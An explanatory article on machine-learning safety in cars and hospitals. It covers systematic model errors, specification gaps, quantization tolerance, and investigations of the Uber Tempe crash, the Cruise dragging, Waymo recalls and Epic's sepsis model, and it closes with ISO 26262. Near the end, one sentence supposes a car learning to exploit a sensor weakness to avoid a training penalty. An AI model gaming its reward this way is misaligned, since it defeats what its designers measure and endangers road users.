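# Whether a learned system is competent enough to operate safely

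## Correct execution and competence as two separate questions

A machine-learning system takes its behaviour from examples. Programmers write the code that runs it, but a training procedure sets the numbers that decide what the system does with a given input. Safety engineers need to know whether the computer carries out the trained calculation without error (correct execution) and whether that calculation is good enough for the situations in which people will depend on it (competence). These are separate questions, because a system can execute perfectly and still have very little competence.

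Suppose a car detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic whose coefficients come from training). The network turns each picture into a set of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes for any "pedestrian" box that scores above 0.5. A woman in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van, but the network scores her at 0.31, so the car doesn't brake. Afterwards, an engineer runs the same picture through a second, independently written program with the same coefficients and gets 0.31 again. Neither the hardware nor the code was at fault. The trained network maps that picture to 0.31, so running it on a new computer would give the same score.

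### The model and the code that runs it

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a NASA Ames paper on aircraft systems, separates the two questions by defining the trained model and the learned component differently. The trained model is a mathematical mapping, $f: X \to Y$, from possible inputs to outputs. The learned component is the hardware and software that engineers install to compute $f$, together with any steps that prepare the input or process the output. Only the component can overheat or divide by zero.

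The vocabulary of neural networks makes it easy to confuse correct execution with competence. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of a "neuron" that randomly changes its connection while the network is in use. This is an ordinary fault in the underlying software, although it sounds like a problem with what the network learned. A badly chosen training set, however, can produce a poor model even if the software that runs it is flawless. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the established methods for safe software, which catch errors such as bad pointers and division by zero, still apply to the platforms that train and run a model. They are poorly suited to finding errors that come from the limits of the model itself, which road-vehicle standards call functional insufficiencies.

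A wrong output doesn't always hurt anyone. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, describes how an insufficiency in the model, combined with particular data, produces an error that may or may not become a failure of the whole vehicle. If the detector misses a woman in one frame but finds her in the next, a fraction of a second later, the car may still stop in time. So a model can be more or less competent than the car it is part of.

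### Why the errors repeat

Pai argues that a model that no longer learns makes systematic errors. Because $f$ does not change, the same input always produces the same output, so an input that once got a wrong answer will always get that wrong answer.

Engineers usually distinguish systematic errors from random ones. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, as quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), describes random hardware errors as unpredictable events that follow a probability distribution. A systematic error has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the like removes it. The missed pedestrian fits the description of a systematic error. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor backup, since both copies will fail on the same picture.

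How can anyone then speak of a model's probability of failure? The chance lies in the inputs. Pai writes it as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model's answer to input $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ turns up. Suppose that a detector meets 1,000 equally common scenes and always gets three of them wrong. Its failure probability is 0.3%. Put the same detector in a city where those three scenes are ten times as common, and the figure is 3%, though not one coefficient has changed.

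This is why engineers describe the conditions of use, called the operational design domain, before they judge the model. The domain covers the roads, weather, speeds or patients for which the makers intend the system. Pai treats it as a description of the input space $X$, and counts a careful account of how often the inputs occur among its key requirements. Burton doubts that anyone can give a perfect account for something as complicated as automated driving, which makes every failure rate for such a system an approximation.

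Not everyone accepts that the errors are systematic. *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on deep learning in connected devices, holds that the "probabilistic nature of deep learning" undermines the old assumption that software has only systematic faults. The 2021 white paper likewise calls all machine-learning models stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. But most of the randomness comes from training. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different model each time even from the same training set, so two runs may yield detectors that miss different people. Once the makers pick one and freeze it, that source of chance is gone. *VEDLIoT*'s reasons (nobody can guarantee the intended behaviour, and the behaviour depends on the data) are good grounds for expecting many systematic errors, but they don't show that the errors are random. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related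 Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) takes what seems a better position, that software does fail systematically but engineers can still estimate the probability that operation will activate a fault.

The argument does not cover a system that keeps learning in use or one that draws random numbers as it runs. A camera also almost never produces the same picture twice. Slight sensor noise or a small movement changes the pixels, so the box around a pedestrian on the screen may flicker on and off in a way that looks random.

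### Competence as a relation between four things

"Good enough" still needs a definition. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides one, intended to let autonomous systems compute numerical indicators of their own competence. It has four parts: an agent, meaning the algorithms, models and data that do the task; a context, including the hardware as well as the surroundings; the outcomes the agent produces in that context; and an evaluator that compares those outcomes with a standard.

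The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The outcomes include the delivery time, the number of interceptions and the number of damaged doughnuts. The evaluator might be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner or a city official, who may care more about police tickets than the condition of the doughnuts. Loading bread instead of doughnuts doesn't change how hard the task is, but a new requirement to obey every speed limit might, if the truck's designers never planned for one. A full statement of competence specifies the task and all its conditions. For example, the truck can avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with 200 kg on board, at no more than 50 km/h, with the roadside sensors working between 0 and 30 °C.

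Whether a car's automatic braking counts as competent depends on the both the conditions and the standard. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-testing organisation, reports tests in which three 2023 models were driven at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track. When the dummy wore white and the crosswalk had 10 lux of light, the Honda CR-V shed 95% of its speed on average. If the standard is losing at least half its speed, the Honda passes. With the crosswalk lights off and nothing else changed, the average reduction drops to 0%, and the car fails that standard. If the standard is instead a complete stop every time, the Honda fails even with the lights on, because an average of 95% means that it didn't stop completely in at least one of the same runs.

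Context can affect performance in unexpected ways. The Honda CR-V's figure for white clothing fell to 62% when the light was doubled to 20 lux. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, like those on a road worker's outfit, neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at all under any lighting, while the Subaru Forester stopped in every such run but one. The CR-V had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking, but those tests used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating covered only that clothing. IIHS does not know why the strips caused trouble. The tests measure the competence of the whole car, so they cannot show whether the cause was a poorly trained detector, a dazzled sensor or a software bug.

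### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification was the right one. If a car drives both day and night but the specification for its detector covers only daylight, the detector may pass every verification test and still be wrong for the car.

Learned components raise a problem earlier, because much of their specification is missing. According to Salay and colleagues, ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify a component's behaviour and then check each stage of the design against the previous one. A learned component has a training set instead of a specification, and that set covers only some of the inputs the component will receive. Training cannot serve as the verification either, because it is designed to produce a good fit to the training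 examples.

It may be impossible to write a complete specification of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier argument that some perception tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable" because people's everyday categories only partly follow rules, and the rest has to come from examples. On that view, the lack of a specification is the reason for using machine learning, not a sign of carelessness. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For instance, a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall would filter out some false detections. They can also specify what the training data must contain and check the data against that.

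Burton tries to recover more. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test, he argues, until it says what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. He then puts the requirement in the form of a contract,

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

The contract requires the output $M(i)$ to satisfy the guarantees $G$ for every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$ about the operating domain and the rest of the system. It limits the outputs without listing the right answer for every picture. Nobody can prove that $M$ meets the contract for all inputs in a realistic system, so engineers have to infer this from evidence.

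The contract helps identify what went wrong when the detector missed the woman in the dark coat. If the assumptions cover pedestrians half hidden by a van at dusk, and the guarantees allow no miss at that distance, the detector violated its specification and verification should have caught it. If the assumptions exclude such pedestrians, the detector met its specification, and the mistake was letting the car drive where such people step into the road.

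### Cases on the border

Execution and competence can be hard to separate in ordinary steps such as image scaling. A network expects pictures of a fixed size, so code must first resize each picture. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports a test in which models trained on hospital ultrasound images measured fetal heads in images from a cheap handheld probe. When the code squeezed each image directly into the required shape, the mean error was 49.45 mm. When it kept the proportions and filled the rest of the frame with a border, the error was 16.59 mm, with the same images and the same trained models. The measurements from squeezed images were too small in every case, because a head compressed along one axis fits a smaller ellipse.

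The model did not cause that difference. Whether the squeezing counts as faulty execution depends on the specification. If it required the proportions to stay intact, the code had a bug; if it didn't address proportions, the code met the specification, and the specification was at fault. Either way, the component as Pai defines it includes the resizing step, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem. Even with the best preparation available, a 6.9-fold gap between the devices remained, which looks like a shortfall in the models' competence.

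A system can lose accuracy even when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. *SysNoise* (2023) describes how common software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some of them use a faster approximation. Training with one library and running with another is enough to lower accuracy. Across all the mismatches that *SysNoise* covers, including those in decoding, resizing and number formats, the drops reached 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection. Small mismatches can also be harmless, and reading the code doesn't reveal what effect they will have. In *ML-EXray* (2021), a different resizing function changed classification accuracy by 1 to 3% but a standard detection score by only 0.1%, whereas feeding in the colour channels in the wrong order or scaling the pixel values wrongly lowered that score by up to 4%.

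Mislabelled training data raises a different difficulty, which is whether to count the bad labels as a fault. KITTI is a widely used set of driving images with hand-drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had its pedestrians relabelled and found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. A network trained on such labels learns, in part, to treat some pedestrians as background. If the examples are the only specification, a detector that ignores those people meets it. If a written definition of "pedestrian" exists, the labels violate it, and somebody could have found that out before training began. Existing terminology does not settle the question, since Salay and colleagues list defects in the training set among the faults peculiar to machine learning, while Burton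 treats limitations in the data as a cause of insufficiencies in a model that runs without fault.

The number of wrong labels also depends on the standard used. In a follow-up on four datasets, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) counted 22,710 missing boxes across all of KITTI's object classes, equal to 57.4% of the original labels. When they kept only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the count fell to 961, or 2.4%. Many of the "missing" objects are tiny, and some lie in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care". Checking the files can't settle whether a tiny, distant object should have a label, because that depends on the car's task.

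Rounding, finally, looks like a pure matter of execution and turns out not to be. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, and a small chip may work with shorter ones, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the trained model. For a detector with a threshold of 0.5, a shift from 0.501 to 0.499 is enough to lose a pedestrian. One could demand that the chip reproduce every output to the last bit, but that is expensive. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, work out how much difference is tolerable. Let $f$ be the truth, $\hat f_1$ the trained model, $\hat f_2$ the version on the chip and $R$ the largest error that the designers accept. Since

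$$\max|f-\hat f_2| \;\le\; \max|f-\hat f_1| + \max|\hat f_1-\hat f_2|,$$

the chip version is safe as long as it strays from the trained model by no more than $R - \max|f-\hat f_1|$, which is the room that the model's own errors leave.

Valot and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test samples. Its designers had set limits on eight measures of accuracy, and the tightest allowed a difference of at most 0.008. With 32-bit numbers on an embedded processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007. The shorter formats ran on an ordinary server. The 16-bit integer format (0.0004) and the usual 16-bit floating-point format (0.003) stayed within the margin, but a coarser 16-bit format called BF16 (0.02), 12-bit integers (0.02) and 10-bit integers (0.03) exceeded it. When a format exceeds the margin, the guarantee no longer holds and someone must test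 the accuracy again, though the estimator may still be accurate enough. The 4,288 samples also don't cover every flight, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

By the strictest definition, none of these versions executes correctly, because none reproduces the trained model exactly. Valot and colleagues replace exactness with a tolerance based on the accuracy the task requires. Israelsen and colleagues would treat the chip as part of the context, and Pai would treat it as part of the component, but on either account the old verdict has to be checked before it is applied to new hardware. A model that comfortably exceeds its requirement can tolerate more rounding and run on a much less precise chip, while one that only just meets it needs an exact copy.

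## Accidents and failures in which the software ran as designed

Investigators of accidents involving automated systems often find no broken part or program error. The cause may then be a specification that left out a situation or called for the wrong response, or inadequate performance, such as a detector that was not good enough for the scene. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for cars, ISO 26262 covers hardware and software failures, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such failures. Real accidents don't always fit one category.

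### A pedestrian with no predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, which was still in development, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash.

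The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until it was too late to stop.

To predict where an object would go, the software first assigned it a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Most classes came with a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to generate possible paths. Three rules, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes, turned out to be important:

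- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it went on classifying her as a pedestrian.

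The car's records, as NTSB set them out, show these rules at work:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
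| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors supplied the pedestrian's position for more than four seconds, and a few successive positions would have been enough to show that something was moving sideways across the road. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started tracking again. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

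The software then applied its emergency rules. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software responded to an emergency by holding back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator at the start, while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the second was over, the car could brake as hard as the limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the software was to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In this case braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

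With 1.2 seconds remaining before impact, Uber's braking limits left little chance of avoiding the collision, even without the delay. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Hard braking at that point could still have reduced the speed of impact. Earlier, the car had plenty of room to stop. It was 74 m from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact, and a car within those limits needs roughly 42 m to stop from 45 mph: 26 m while the braking builds up and 16 m after that.

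The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. According to NTSB, both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before impact.

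The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes. The finding reflects the operator's role as the main safeguard for an unfinished system, and is not evidence that the system could drive competently.

There was no known malfunction. The specification was clearly at fault, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB. The software also performed poorly, as its classification of the pedestrian kept changing. Both problems contributed to the failure. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the software could have predicted from her speed that she would cross, and if it had kept her tracking history when the label changed, the changes would have done less harm.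 The NTSB describes the development of automated driving as reliant on machine learning, and classifying objects is typically a learned task. The rule that discarded the tracking history looks more like a decision by engineers.

Uber later changed that rule, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. It then ran the sensor data from the accident through a version of the software from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that the new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show which changes made the difference.

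### Cars that stopped and then moved off

The Tempe car failed to stop. In several later cases a driverless car stopped when it should have and then moved again too soon.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, and the analysis appeared in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had therefore tried to pull out of traffic.

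Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, and the software pulled over as designed. But it had misclassified the collision, which is a performance shortfall. The specification was also weak because it let the car move after a collision without first locating the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November.

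Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some had slowed or stopped for a school bus and then driven on before its stop signals ended. American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus flashes its red lights and holds out its stop arm. Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

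Two parts of the software combined to produce the behaviour. Waymo had long included features to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the behaviour before a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car out of the way.

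Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed corrected software that no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour.

The filing doesn't contain the documents needed to determine whether this was a malfunction. If Waymo's specification already put the bus's stop signals first, the August release violated it, and the cause was a development error, which counts as a malfunction. If the specification never ranked the two duties, it was incomplete. The new prediction method may also have found obstructions where there were none. It is unclear from the filing whether that method was learned.

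The recall did not end the problem. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district in Texas reported 19 incidents to NHTSA, five of which happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five could have involved cars that had not yet received the correction, but that cannot explain the incident on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading children.

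NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and asked a human remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Although a person gave the wrong answer, the software had needed to ask about a bus with its lights flashing in clear daylight, and one wrong reply was enough for the car to proceed. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

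In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the correction was in place, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The later violations may have come from the original conflict, from mistakes like the one in January, or from something else.

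That month Waymo also announced a recall over a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account based on reporting by the car site Carscoops, the car correctly recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction.

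Waymo's analysis found that the software did not reliably keep following an officer's command while the officer was out of view. As in Tempe, the software stopped using information it had already acquired. It had recognized the hand signals, so better recognition wouldn't have helped. The car needed a rule or learned behavior of treating an order to stop as valid until someone withdrew it. The published accounts don't establish whether Waymo had specified such a rule.

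### Hazards the cars detected, and some they may have missed

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit and failed to stop, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The incident led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes cars on faster roads that may slow but not stop after they detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross. The likelier causes are therefore a poor estimate of how dangerous the water was and a rule that called for too mild a response, rather than a failure of detection alone. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, which kept cars away from some floods but did not improve how they respond to one.

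A recall over freeway construction zones is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives as possible reasons that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Wrong priorities suggest a problem in the specification or the planning software, while failure to recognise the zone is a performance shortfall. The "and/or" wording does not show how many incidents had each cause, or both.

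The remedy depends on the cause. New training examples might help a detector that misses traffic cones, but they don't help a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but the problem came back. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, reports that the department cited repeated entries into active work zones despite earlier corrective action.

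Tiền Phong reported that eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. The resulting recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

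Recalls for such behaviour tend to cover a whole fleet because cars that run the same software share its shortcomings, whereas a batch of weak bolts may affect one car in fifty. In the school-bus filing, Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%. This means that any of the cars might have passed a bus in the same circumstances, not that every one did. Copies of a frozen model likewise all fail on the same picture.

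### A hospital alarm that missed most cases

A medical model's failure to raise an alarm is harder to notice than a car driving into a work zone, because the patient's illness may look like an ordinary late diagnosis. Finding the problem can take a study of thousands of records.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

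The Michigan study evaluated Epic's sepsis model by its area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

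Nothing in the study suggested that the hospital's computers had calculated the scores incorrectly, so the main problem was the model's insufficient performance. The specification may have contributed, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes when it developed the model, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model can learn to predict which patients will receive a sepsis code and still be poor at detecting sepsis early enough to help. Epic disputed the findings, partly because the Michigan team had not tuned the model to the hospital.

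Epic revised the model in 2022. That October, the health news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures measure only the older version's performance at one hospital.

### Unsafe software that nobody trained

Conventional, hand-written software can fail in the same way. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On each flight one sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response, as its requirements specified. Those requirements were unsafe. They allowed a single sensor to activate MCAS. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted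 activation, but it had not tested that assumption with all the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off in the cockpit.

### What a case report can and cannot establish

A single well-documented accident is enough to prove that a failure mechanism is real. The Tempe crash showed that a car can fail to brake for a person in the road even when its sensors work and its software runs without error. The case is convincing because the car recorded each classification and predicted path, so investigators could trace the failure step by step. Recall filings are weaker evidence because the manufacturer writes them and they often include only a sentence or two on the cause.

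Investigators also depend on what a company tells them. Quinn Emanuel found that when Cruise's staff met with regulators the day after the San Francisco collision, they did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. The dragging was the most important fact for judging the software, and an outside observer could easily have missed it.

Case reports can't show how common a failure is, because they leave out the occasions when the system worked. The 12 citations in Waymo's school-bus filing would mean a failure rate of 1.2% if its cars had met 1,000 stopped buses in that period, and 0.012% if they had met 100,000. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides more than half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*, 2026), but that figure doesn't help much, because most of those trips may never pass a school bus with its lights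 on.

Comparing Waymo cars with human drivers requires counting violations the same way for both. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, according to the NTSB. That doesn't make the Waymo car's behaviour safe, and one incident isn't enough to tell whether people or Waymo cars break the rule more often. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figures.

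Reported cases aren't a representative sample of failures. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so a violation there was much more likely to be discovered than one near a bus without cameras. Injuries and striking videos attract attention, while a car that brakes slightly late on an empty road probably goes unreported. So if one mistake has fifty reports and another has two, the first isn't necessarily 25 times as common.

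A clean record can also mislead. The NTSB noted that Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Between September 2016 and that crash, the fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car. Uber's cars were the striking vehicle in only two. One hit a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after its operator had taken the wheel to avoid oncoming traffic. None of these incidents pointed to a problem with people crossing between junctions.

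Hindsight makes an accident seem easier to foresee than it was. A reader of the Tempe timeline already knows that the "vehicle" or "other" is a woman with a bicycle, so each change of label looks like a warning. The engineers did not know this when they wrote the rules, and similar changes of label may often have passed without harm. The one-second delay was meant to limit reactions to false alarms, and the NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system expected to produce them. Judging the delay only by this crash would ignore any crashes it prevented, such as rear-end collisions caused by needless braking.

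Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. Engineers who know how an accident happened can nearly always change the software to handle it. Uber reran the Tempe data on its changed software, which was a useful check that the changes dealt with the known failure, but it tested only one scene, which the engineers had already studied. Waymo validated its school-bus correction before installing it, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterward.

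It is fairer to judge a design by what its makers knew, or could have found out, before the accident. This is hard to establish for the school-bus recall, because the fault appeared only when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature, and Waymo has not published the tests it ran on the August release. The evidence on Tempe is much clearer. Uber's operators told NTSB that they occasionally came across people crossing between junctions. Uber had trained the operators to expect jaywalkers but left jaywalking out of the software's design.

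## How road-vehicle safety standards treat insufficient performance

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in cars, is based on the assumption that a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. Its rules cover faults that could make the car do something else. Uber's test car in Tempe had no known fault, so those rules would not have addressed the cause of the crash. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such cases in another standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). In December 2024 it added ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts both standards to learned components.

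### Malfunctions and integrity levels

Under ISO 26262, engineers first identify how a vehicle function could malfunction, such as brakes that come on by themselves. They then rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where avoiding it is difficult or impossible.

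A table converts the ratings into an integrity level, called an ASIL. In the version that Abbaspour and colleagues reprint, the level depends only on the sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labeled QM, for "quality management", meaning that a car company's ordinary quality control is enough. Half of the table's 36 combinations are QM. Unintended airbag deployment is rated D, and losing the rear lights on both sides is rated A.

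Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, and every requirement derived from it inherits the goal's level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. Tables in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, list development techniques and grade how strongly each is recommended at each level. Graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced service running after an error, gets the highest grade at levels C and D, while running independent copies in parallel gets it only at D.

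Most of these measures prevent coding mistakes or limit the damage when a chip fails. They would help ensure that the pedestrian detector computes a score of 0.31 whenever the trained model defines it as 0.31, but they wouldn't raise the score.

### What the 2017 comparison found

Salay and colleagues reviewed the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software: the missing specification, the definition of a hazard, the kinds of fault, how much of a system engineers hand over to machine learning, and the required software techniques.

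Part 6 of ISO 26262 listed 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to single units of software. Salay and colleagues sorted those 34 by whether engineers could use them on a learned component as they stood, could adapt them, or could not use them at all. About 40% could not be used at all. For instance, a ban on using one variable name for two purposes makes sense for a C program but cannot apply to a list of trained coefficients. Code walk-throughs would need adapting, because nobody can read a neural network line by line. Fault injection carried over easily, since an engineer can cut a network's connections or change its weights at random and observe the effect.

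This count measures only whether a technique can be applied, not whether it finds dangerous weaknesses. Boundary-value analysis counted as applicable because it tests the component from outside. The boundaries are obvious for a program that takes a speed as input, but it is much less clear where the boundary lies between pictures that contain a pedestrian and pictures that don't. Salay and colleagues also found that most of the highly recommended techniques that remained applicable were for the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lowest.

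ISO 26262 defined hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition because a driver can also come to harm without any malfunction, for example by overestimating the driver-assistance system and no longer watching the road. They were less worried about failures such as a car learning to exploit a weakness in its sensors. The car might avoid a penalty in training by failing to detect how close it drives to other vehicles. They attributed this to a faulty reward function, which the existing standard could handle as a fault.

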